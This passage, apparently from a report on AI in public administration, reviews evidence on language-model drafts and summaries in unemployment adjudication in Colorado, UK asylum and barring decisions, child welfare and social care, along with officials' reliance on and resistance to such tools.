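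Chen and colleagues report that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* repeats the figure. It appears to be a relative increase and to come from the experiment, not the pilot. Accuracy in the experiment rose by an average of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%, or about 44% in relative terms. Readers could easily mistake the 40% for percentage points, which would mean accuracy rose from 49% to 89%, when a 40% relative increase would raise it only to about 69%.

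Digital Government Hub also states that the chatbot made it easier for caseworkers to learn the rules. Chen and colleagues call the evidence for this promising but inconclusive, because the pilot was small and too few people answered the final survey.

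## Drafts written by a language model and edited by officials

When a language model drafts a letter or a list of questions, the official responsible for it can accept, trim, rewrite or discard the draft. These choices show different degrees of reliance, but none is right or wrong in itself. Sending a good draft unchanged is sensible, and a thorough rewrite may remove something useful.

Researchers usually measure this kind of reliance by comparing the wording of the draft with that of the final version. One method counts the trigrams (runs of three consecutive words or characters) that the two versions share. This count can be a poor guide to how much an official changed the meaning. Suppose a model drafts this question for someone who left a job: "Did you report the safety problem to your manager before you quit?" It contains ten three-word runs. An official who replaces "before" with "after"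 changes the meaning but keeps seven of them. If the official instead writes "Had you raised this hazard with a supervisor by the time you left?", the meaning stays the same but none of the original runs remain.

Estimates of how much of a draft officials keep also depend on the measure used. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, compared drafts with 919 replies that doctors sent at a Dutch hospital. When doctors started from a blank page, their replies typically shared 16% of their words with the unused draft. When doctors started from the draft but seemed to have dropped most of it, one measure put the typical overlap at 1% and another at 58%. Estimates also depend on whether the kept text is counted as a share of the draft or of the final document. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a long form that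 a professional completed from a model's draft. The professional kept 7.9% of the draft's text, which made up 20.5% of the professional's answers.

### How a draft can set the agenda

Similarity scores can't show what the official would have written without the draft. For example, a claimant might mention in passing that unsafe staffing was one reason for quitting. If the model drafts three questions about dates and notice periods, and the official completely rewrites all three, the similarity score will be close to zero, but the questionnaire will still have no question about safety.

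Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, found signs that drafts influence the people who edit them. Six cancer doctors in Boston first answered simulated patient messages by themselves and later edited drafts by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but less often told patients to come in for an examination. The edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies.

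Busy doctors may have wanted to include some of the extra advice anyway if typing it took no time, but that doesn't explain the missing instructions for patients to come in. The doctors also agreed with each other much more when they edited drafts than when they worked without them (0.52 compared with 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agencies want consistent decisions, but officials who start from the same draft can all leave out the same things.

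A model's style also persists through editing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a model's text to match their own style, but the result remained closer to the model's style than to their unaided writing. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes comparing themes as well as sentences, so that a reworded question counts as the same question. But researchers also need versions that officials wrote without a draft to find out what a draft led them to omit.

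### The Colorado trial

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) collected such versions in a randomised trial with Colorado's labour department. The department's adjudicators decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for unemployment benefits. If the claimant and employer disagree or a detail is unclear, the adjudicator sends them questions, and the exchange can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep a personal bank of questions in a spreadsheet and adapt them to each case.

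One model in the trial's tool read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation that the claimant had fallen asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selected topics and could add instructions, and a second model then drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Both were versions of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model that the department could run on its own secure systems. The researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

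Eight adjudicators wrote questionnaires for 200 old claims in which the worker had quit, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. The comparisons also included the model's unedited drafts and the questionnaires the department had originally sent.

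| Comparison | Number | What reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool or without it | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Adjudicators with the tool or the model alone | 202 | Adjudicators with the tool (p < 0.001) |
| The model alone or the original questionnaire | 90 | The model, 54% to 31%, with 14% ties (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicators without the tool or the original questionnaire | 105 | The adjudicators, 56% to 26% (p = 0.001) |

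All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it cut average drafting time by only 4 seconds, which could easily be due to chance, and did not improve average quality. Judging by the reported p-value, a true saving of about half a minute would also fit the data. Adjudicators said the tool sped up easy cases, but in complex ones they spent the time saved on drafting on editing instead.

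The questionnaires also grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. Adjudicators sent questions in 87% of cases with or without the tool, so it did not lead them to contact more people. The tool gave claimants and employers more to answer, but reviewers saw no improvement.

Alternating weeks with and without the tool may have hidden a small benefit, because an adjudicator who learned from the tool to ask about a certain topic could have asked about it the following week without help. The trial also ended before anyone answered the questions, so the results can't show whether the tool would have led to quicker or more accurate decisions.

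### Why past work was an easy comparison

Magesh and colleagues describe the model as significantly better than the historical questionnaires, which overstates the evidence from 90 comparisons with a p-value of 0.1. The adjudicators working without AI beat the questionnaires by a wider margin than the model did (30 percentage points, compared with 23).

The trial gave adjudicators several advantages over the people who had first handled these claims. The department had picked them partly for their interest in the project, and they may have been more skilled than average. They had no backlog, could see the relevant facts on one screen, and knew that someone would examine their work. A department that gave staff the tool and compared the results with old files would have credited the tool with improvements that came from these conditions.

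Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and would therefore probably help during a surge in claims. The claim of similar performance doesn't fit their own finding that reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided work to the model's. The claim about surges is more plausible, because a backlog of thousands of claims may make a person's drafts worse but doesn't affect the model's. But the trial did not test whether overworked adjudicators write better questions with the model's drafts than without them.

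### Too much reliance, too little, or neither

The paper reports no evidence that adjudicators relied on the tool too much or too little. They submitted 22% of the model's drafts unedited and discarded only 1% almost entirely, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the model's own. These results rule out the crudest failures, approving every draft unread or ignoring the tool, at least in this group.

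Officials' edits do not rule out overreliance, because an edited draft may still contain the model's worst question. Leaving a draft unedited does not prove overreliance either, since the draft may have been good. Testing for overreliance requires drafts with known faults. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that used such drafts. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 draft replies, four of which contained errors, and missed about two thirds of the faulty ones.

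Average quality did not change, but this does not show that adjudicators used the drafts well. Quality would stay the same if they ignored the model's ideas, or if its good questions helped as much as its bad ones hurt. The longer questionnaires suggest that the drafts did influence what adjudicators asked.

The low discard rate also provides limited information, because adjudicators got a draft only after choosing its topics and so had less reason to discard it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received an answer. Staff there used only 19.4% of the drafts.

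The first step of the Colorado tool, in which adjudicators choose from the model's list of topics, may matter more for reliance than the second, in which they edit the questions it drafts. Similarity scores compare the drafted questions with the final ones, so they don't measure reliance on the list, which adjudicators used consistently. If the list leaves out a topic, the questionnaire will too, unless the adjudicator thinks of it. In an early account of the project for the US Department of Labor, Zeichner, Perez and colleagues said that the AI would support "non-discretionary" parts of the work, such as sorting claims. Choosing what to ask a claimant requires more judgment, because the answers supply the facts for the decision.

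The 22% is also an average across only eight adjudicators, so two of them could have accepted nearly nine in ten drafts and the other six none. All eight said editing the drafts was important, which makes this less likely, but people's habits can differ widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the share of words that physicians changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

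If a quarter of all adjudicators would send drafts without reading them, a random sample of eight would include none of them about one time in ten (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). The department's sample was not random, and managers are unlikely to pick careless staff for a trial, so the chance of missing them was probably higher.

Habits may also change after months of use or when work piles up. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found that, after busy junior doctors had edited summaries of hospital stays, those drafted by a model contained slightly more made-up details than those drafted by physicians. The Colorado trial is good evidence that interested, capable staff with enough time will edit a model's drafts, but it provides little evidence about new recruits who have many claims to clear by a deadline.

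### A possible gain for weaker adjudicators

Two of the eight adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed. These two asked 1.1 more questions on average with it, and reviewers strongly preferred their work with the tool to work done without it. Without the tool, their questionnaires were clearly worse than their colleagues', but with it the gap disappeared. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such a tool could make a claimant's treatment depend less on which adjudicator gets the case.

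The result rests on 96 comparisons, all involving the work of the same two people. More comparisons of their work would make it more certain that the tool helped them, but not that it would help others like them. The paper also suggests that the tool may help less experienced staff, although the researchers grouped adjudicators by their answer to a survey question, not by experience.

Weaker staff may also be worse at noticing a draft's mistakes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited it removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This was a single error, but it suggests that an agency should test drafts on new staff before relying on the drafts to train or support them.

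### Satisfied users and small savings

Only half of the Colorado adjudicators thought the tool saved them time, so they were more realistic than some of its supporters. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, from Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, describes a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions", although the trial did not time decisions. The project won a national award in 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the project stood out for its commitment to evaluation, which is a better reason to praise it than its claimed speed.

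The gap between impressions and measurements is wider in policing. Axon advertised that Draft One, its tool for writing police reports from body-camera audio, had cut one department's writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that this figure came from officers' own estimates, and that a randomised trial in New Hampshire found no meaningful saving. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed officers after a trial at one agency. Of those who had used the tool, 48% said it saved time, but users' and non-users' opinions of its speed did not differ significantly.

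Reading the draft seems to take up much of the time it saves in writing. Police in Anchorage stopped using Draft One after three months partly for this reason, according to EFF, a digital rights group. At the Dutch hospital, doctors who kept a good part of the draft spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. But they spent longer reading before they began (53 seconds, compared with 34), and the total time was almost the same (153 and 157 seconds).

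Users may have good reason to like AI drafts even when the drafts don't save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one from scratch. That benefits staff, but an agency can't count it as faster or better service to claimants.

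### A central bank's results on two tasks

Drafts have brought larger gains elsewhere. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial, found that documents generally got higher quality ratings when clinicians edited a model's draft than when they wrote them by hand, with no clear difference in time. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) found both a gain and a loss in an experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland.

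Staff chose either to answer questions about an insurance company's long annual report or to analyse insurance data. Within each task, the researchers randomly gave some staff an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Task | Quality without AI | Quality with AI | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.89 out of 4 | 2.21 out of 4 | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data | 36.5 out of 40 | 32.3 out of 40 | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

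With AI, quality rose by 17% on documents and fell by 12% on data. These figures are approximate because people timed themselves and about a quarter dropped out before the end. Part of the gain on documents came from longer answers. Two of the questions invited a plain "yes" or "no", which earned at most 1 point out of 4. Without AI, 35% of people gave such an answer to one of these questions and 25% to the other, compared with under 5% of those with AI. The tool did well when the answer was in one section of the report and worse when people had to combine information from several.

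The experiment can't show that the same person would gain from AI on documents and lose on data, because people with data skills tended to choose the data task. They scored over 90% without help, so the tool could worsen their work much more than it could improve it. Of the AI users who answered a later survey, 66% called the tool effective or very effective. That figure combines the two tasks, so an agency that looked only at satisfaction would have missed the drop in quality on the data task.

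As in Colorado, weaker performers seemed to benefit most. On documents, people who scored in the bottom half of a first test without AI improved from 1.38 to 2.12 with the tool. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time. The top half's scores fell less with the tool (from 2.67 to 2.28) than without it (from 2.72 to 2.05), so stronger staff may have benefited too.

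Both experiments used models now well behind the best available. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes with data and write better questions for claimants, but it would do less to reduce the time officials spend reading. The Irish staff probably saved 17 minutes because the tool searched a long report for them, whereas Colorado's adjudicators still had to read the claim to judge whether the draft asked the right questions.

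## Machine-written summaries and case records

Colorado's adjudicators could judge a drafted question because they had read the claim. A summary is for someone who has not read the source, or who read it weeks ago and has forgotten much of it. That reader can find an omission only by going back to the source, which is the work the agency bought the tool to avoid.

A caseworker can check every sentence of a summary against the interview transcript and still miss what the summary left out. If it omits one very important page of a 50-page transcript, a caseworker who reads ten pages at random has a one in five chance of reading that page.

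Omissions also make reliance harder to measure, because an official who starts from a summary has no earlier judgment to compare with the final decision. The best way to measure the summary's influence is to give some officials the summary and others the full file, then compare their decisions.

### Four kinds of error

In a hypothetical asylum interview, a woman says police came to her home twice. On the second visit they beat her brother and demanded to know where she was. She left the country four days later. A summary could get her account wrong in four ways.

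| Error | What the summary contains | How a reader could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Police issued a warrant for her arrest." | Search the transcript for a warrant |
| Distortion | "Police beat her on their second visit." | Compare the sentence with the passage behind it |
| Omission | Both visits and the beating, but not the demand to know where she was | Read the whole transcript |
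| Change of emphasis | "Her family had some contact with the police." | Read the passage and judge whether the wording is fair |

The omission could do the most damage here, because the demand is the evidence that the police were looking for her. The categories overlap, though. If a father's file reads "drank heavily until 2019" and the summary leaves out "until 2019", the omission is also a distortion.

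A change of emphasis is hard to prove in a single case, since each word may be defensible, but it can show up across many cases. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes research on case notes that language models generated or summarised. The models applied words like "complex" and "disabled" to men significantly more often than to women. They were more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe those needs in milder terms. A social worker who read one of these summaries would have no reason to suspect a bias, and could treat women worse without holding any stereotype.

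### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. In 2024 it tested two language model tools, and it published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries.

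| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

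The Home Office chose two offices for each pilot because they were available. The evaluation does not mention random assignment, and staff logged their own cases, so the time savings are rough estimates. The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the comparison group's time, which implies that people spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 with one. The policy tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when staff wrote the decision.

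Most users liked the summaries. Of the 26 who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in it. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so anyone who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the passage behind it. Some users said they saved little time as a result. The policy tool gave references, and users had to open the full official note before relying on it.

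The Home Office concluded that neither tool affected the quality of decisions. For the summaries, reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found that a similar proportion met the standard. But technical specialists had read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Staff handled those cases as usual, without a summary. The pilot therefore did not test whether caseworkers would have caught the faulty summaries.

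The comparison could also easily have missed any harm. Asylum decisions often fall short of the Home Office's own standards with or without AI, and only 52% met them in its 2024 checks, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. With a pass rate near half, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases in the summary pilot, and they checked only a sample. If the specialists had let the faulty summaries through, and half of those summaries had turned a sound decision into an unsound one, the pass rate would have dropped by less than 5 points.

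The evaluation looked for overreliance by interviewing caseworkers. None of the 11 interviewed about the summaries felt that the tool had influenced their decisions, but a caseworker who had missed a fact because the summary omitted it would have given the same answer. The Home Office already had a set of real summaries with known faults. For a better test, it could have attached them to old, closed claims and counted how many caseworkers noticed the faults.

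### The asylum tools in late 2026

Both tools are now in general use. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the policy tool reached all caseworkers in July 2025. Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that the summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026 (*Asylum*, 2026).

Most of what the public knows about how well the Home Office's two AI asylum tools perform comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and had earlier published a critical *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), but its error figures come from the Home Office's own checks.

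Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, and 45 of them (22%) failed. Summaries get a second review if they fail or if a checker flags them. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 56 summaries had a second review and 30 of them failed it. If the second review is more reliable than the first, about 15% of the sample was unfit for use. With a random sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 20%.

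Open Rights Group contrasts these rates with the pilot's 9%, but the two checks used different standards. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office's current rule, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in a case or scores badly on factual consistency. Checkers also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this alone does not fail it. They could still fail a badly incomplete summary as not useful, but the newer rates probably miss some omissions that the pilot would have counted.

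More importantly, specialists no longer check each summary before a caseworker reads it, as they did in the pilot. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, but Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked about 0.3% of them, based on some 70,000 cases in four months. A sample of 203 is large enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but checking it protects only the claimants whose summaries are included. At a 15% failure rate, caseworkers receive 150 faulty summaries in every 1,000.

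Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which Illingworth says received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had summarised only a tenth of those 70,000 cases, a 15% failure rate would mean about 1,000 faulty summaries. Caseworkers may have noticed many of these without reporting them, since people often work around errors. But seven reports are not evidence that staff reliably catch what the specialists used to remove.

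Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. A careful reader would find anything the summary left out. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing the transcript, so the summary must have replaced some of the reading. That is likely, but someone who already knows the outline of a story can read all of it faster. Logs of how long each page of the transcript stayed open would help settle the question.

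Applicants are the people most likely to spot an omission in a summary. They can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI in their case.

National figures do not confirm that the tools have sped up the system. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect these numbers, so the figures do not show that the tools caused the slowdown.

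A minister confirmed in August that specialists had stopped testing the policy tool. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it decides what to inspect next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

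### Referrals about people who work with children

Another British agency's AI summaries include the source references that the asylum pilot lacked. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer staff who may pose a risk to the DBS, where a triage team reviews each referral first. Since 2026 a language model has summarized the evidence for the team, with a citation for every point. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the source of these details, the agency's official transparency record, published in October 2026.

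The system automatically attaches the summary to a case when a caseworker first opens it. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month, or three or four each per working day. That allows roughly two hours per case, so the agency's rule that staff must review the source material looks realistic, at least for shorter files. It would be less realistic if managers used the summaries to justify giving each person more cases.

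The agency tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of at most 60 pages each, then on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if the tool had made no serious omissions in the 140 real cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or around 25 cases a month.

The record lists overreliance as a risk, along with inaccuracies and omissions. Automated checks help catch invented or distorted statements by testing whether each statement in the summary follows from the passages the software retrieved. But if the search misses a page, the summary can be faithful to the other pages and cite them correctly while still omitting what the missed page contained.

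At this stage, an omission matters more if it leads the DBS to close a case than if it leads it to pursue one. If the DBS is minded to bar someone, it sends them the evidence and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they have a chance to point out a mistake. If a summary omits the worst allegation and triage closes the case, perhaps nobody else will look at the file. As with calls that child welfare screeners close, the agency learns of the mistake only if something else happens later.

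### Reading a long family file

Summaries save the most time on long files, where a model may also be least reliable. Moon, Tamura and colleagues tested this with a large Canadian child welfare agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long and wanted to know whether a model could use case notes to track those families' progress.

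Each family had a plan with specific activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The model first summarised each note, then used that summary to classify whether the note showed work or progress on an activity. Anything missing from the summary could not inform the classification. A researcher read the same 6,031 notes from 100 cases, asked colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones, and made her own judgments. In the table, kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

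| Length of case | Model and researcher agreed | Kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes that the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Agreement was lower in the two groups of longer cases, though no lower in the longest group than in the one below it. The model missed about one in seven relevant notes regardless of case length. In longer cases, however, it more often reported progress where the researcher found none.

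Moon and colleagues traced many of the errors to specific causes. When a plan required a family to enhance its "support system", a term with a particular meaning in social work, the model counted almost any mention of support. It missed a note about a mother's stay in hospital because the note used the hospital's initials and a mental health term, "Form 1". The researchers had also removed names for privacy, which made it harder for the model to match actions to the right parent, so a tool with access to names might do better.

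Other disagreements were not clearly errors. One plan told the agency to connect two separated parents with a mediator, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated instead. Colleagues at the agency thought managers might not count this as progress on the plan, although caseworkers often go beyond their duties to build trust with a family. Any summary of that note would have to take a side on whether the caseworker's mediation was progress.

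In the longest cases, new crises often disrupted the plan. A parent under house arrest, for example, could no longer leave home to visit a child. The model often labelled notes about such problems as relevant to the plan, so a supervisor who saw only the labels might think a family in growing trouble was on track.

The study used Llama 3.1, a small model similar to Colorado's. The best current models would probably recognise more abbreviations and jargon, but their summaries would still have to follow either the managers' or the caseworkers' idea of progress. No caseworker made a decision with the output, so the study measures the model's errors but not anyone's reliance on the model.

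### Records that begin as recordings

The Canadian model used notes that people had written, but in Britain software increasingly writes the notes too. AI tools record a social worker's conversation with a client, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template (Meers, Leishman and Salter, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, 2026). By early 2026, 85 local authorities used such tools in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

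That count comes from *Scribe and Prejudice*, a February 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that summarised the findings. Many interviewees were enthusiastic and said the tools saved them time.

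They also described errors. One summary recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned, and other transcripts contained words that had nothing to do with the conversation. Even someone unfamiliar with the case can easily notice nonsense, but a false warning about suicide looks like something a careful social worker would write, and a colleague who reads it later would be reluctant to ignore it.

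Parker (2026), who works at the Institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that social workers differed hugely in how long they spent reviewing the tools' output. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reproduces a related finding, that social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote but held very different views of how accurate the tools were. An agency's statement that a social worker has approved every note could therefore mean a line-by-line comparison or a quick glance. Employers do little to find out which. The study judged their approach to evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

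Thirty-nine interviews can't show how common the errors are or how many remain after checking. People can describe only the mistakes that someone noticed, so interviews will tend to reveal invented details but miss omissions.

Unlike a caseworker reading an asylum summary, social workers took part in the conversation, so they can check the note against their own memory. Allegheny County's screeners could check their tool against the phone call in much the same way. A social worker's memory is useful only while it is fresh, so one who reviews a note the same afternoon should catch more errors than one who clears a backlog on Friday. Other people who open the file later don't have that memory. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the researchers' warning that inaccuracies in care records could affect decisions about people.

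### How one wrong sentence spreads

In a hypothetical case, a mother mentions during a home visit that she sometimes thought about harming herself after her first child was born, eight years ago. The tool records this as "Mother reports thoughts of self-harm," without noting when she had them.

1. The social worker is behind with her notes, skims this one and approves it. The sentence now appears under her name, as if she had observed it herself.
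2. Two months later a new worker takes over. He was not at the visit, so he trusts the note and copies the concern into his assessment of the family.
3. A manager asks a language model to summarise the file. Because the concern appears in two documents by two people, it looks well supported, and the model puts it near the top.
4. A teacher calls about missed school days. The screener would normally close such a report, but she sees the line about self-harm and sends the report for investigation.
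5. The investigator finds little wrong and closes the case. The county's database now contains one more investigation of this family.
6. A neighbour calls the following year. The county's risk score counts earlier investigations, so it comes out higher than it would have, and the screener has another reason to investigate.
7. When developers retrain the score, they use this family's history. If the extra attention has led to a child's removal, the new model learns that families with such histories tend to lose their children.

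A score like Allegheny County's uses administrative data, so it would never process the false sentence itself. The error reaches the score through what officials did because of the sentence, which also makes it hard to undo. If the mother later sees her file and has the note corrected, the investigation stays in the database, and nothing there shows that it began with a mistake.

The effects of an omission are harder to notice. If a summary understates a woman's difficulty with washing and dressing, she may receive fewer hours of care. Her record would then suggest that she managed with little help. A model trained to estimate people's needs from the care they received would underestimate the needs of others like her.

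Even rare errors add up in a long file. Families in the Canadian study had an average of 73 notes. If 1% of notes contained a serious mistake that survived checking, and the mistakes were independent, about half of files of that length would contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁷³ ≈ 0.52). In the longest cases, which averaged about 124 notes, the share would be 71%.

No study has followed a language model's error through all seven steps, but there is evidence for some of them. A technical fault in Allegheny County showed that wrong entries change scores. Complaints from the county's screeners about reports made by feuding parents suggest that a doubtful entry can count against a family for years.

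Mistakes in records written by people can also affect the scores trained on them. Social workers who write up a visit from memory forget things and mix up dates, and a full recording may preserve details that a tired person would miss. Machine-written records could contain fewer errors than the ones they replace, but nobody has yet made a good comparison. However, individual workers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out across thousands of files. A tool that describes women's needs in milder terms repeats that mistake in every office that uses it, and a score trained on those records would reflect the pattern as if women's needs really were milder.

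## Refusal, workarounds and unsanctioned use

Social workers who skim a machine-written note have still accepted the software that wrote it. Other officials avoid the tools their agency provides, enter whatever information will produce the result they want, or use unapproved public chatbots. Agency records usually show little of this.

### What counts as resistance

Resistance means refusing or undermining a tool because you object to its role in the work, rather than because you doubt its answers. Suppose jobcentre software recommends a training course for anyone it rates at high risk of long-term unemployment. Four counsellors each have a client with a high rating, and none of them books the course. One way to tell their reasons apart is to ask what each would do if shown that the ratings were accurate.

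| Counsellor's reason | What the counsellor does after seeing proof of accuracy | Name for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The client starts a job on Monday, which the software doesn't know | Follows most ratings but still doesn't book this course | Justified disagreement |
| The software once got a client badly wrong | Doubts the proof and goes on ignoring the ratings | Algorithm aversion |
| The counsellor never opened the page with the rating | Carries on as before, unless the page becomes easier to find | Disuse |
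| Software should have no say in who gets help | Accepts the proof and still refuses | Resistance |

The four departures from the advice would look identical in the agency's records. A manager who attributed them all to aversion might order training on the software's accuracy, which would be the wrong remedy for most of these counsellors.

The test is imperfect, because people may not know how they would react to such proof. They may also tell a manager that the tool makes mistakes because that is safer than saying they object on principle. But some objections clearly don't depend on accuracy. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes harms to the fairness of the decision-making process itself. For example, a parent who can't find out why a score is high has a complaint even if the score is right.

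Resistance in this strict sense may be uncommon. In the meetings that researchers transcribed, Douglas County teams disputed many scores but showed no principled resistance to the tool.

### Social workers who blend, ignore or defer

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools, one American and two British. Nine said the tool might change their decision, but they would combine it with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Five described a tool that made no difference to their decisions, and one deferred to it in some cases. Two people fitted two of these categories. At two of the four sites, staff were not yet using the tool in everyday work, so some answers were guesses about how they would behave.

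Those who combined the tool's score with their own judgment usually knew what data the tool used and admitted that human judgment has limits. One used the score as a prompt to ask "am I being biased here?" when the same family came up again. Those who ignored the tool often knew little about it. Some thought such tools couldn't use case notes, although both AI tools in the study did.

Snow classifies all five workers who ignored the tool as averse to algorithms, but the accuracy test suggests that some had better reasons. One worker forwarded every report that met the agency's criteria, even when the score was low. If the law sets those criteria, even an accurate score doesn't change whether a report meets them.

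Another worker had visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. This worker complained repeatedly about out-of-date data, saw no improvement and stopped relying on the tool. A colleague kept using it despite having the same out-of-date data. Managers had invited her to join a pilot to improve the data, and she worked around the problem by giving partner organisations two weeks' notice to update their information on the children she planned to discuss. More up-to-date data would probably have satisfied both workers.

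This fits earlier experiments that Snow cites. People gave up on an algorithm sooner than on a person who had made the same mistake, but they were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it slightly. Managers who treat every complaint as resistance may therefore make staff less willing to use the tool.

Practitioners who combine a tool's rating with their own judgment can still judge badly. Snow asked practitioners about an imaginary boy whom the tool rated as low risk despite poor school attendance. The week before, staff had closed an almost identical case in which the child turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would now be more cautious, which Snow counts as a bias towards memorable events. By this and similar signs, seven of the nine who combined the two showed some bias. That may be too harsh, since a near-identical case that ended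 badly is some evidence about the new one, and Snow accepts that the interviews can't rule out that practitioners were responding rationally to that evidence.

### Employment counsellors and the purpose of a prediction

Even an accurate prediction does not determine how to help a jobseeker. Portugal's national employment agency uses software that rates each unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes how counsellors then choose the help, such as retraining or work on a CV.

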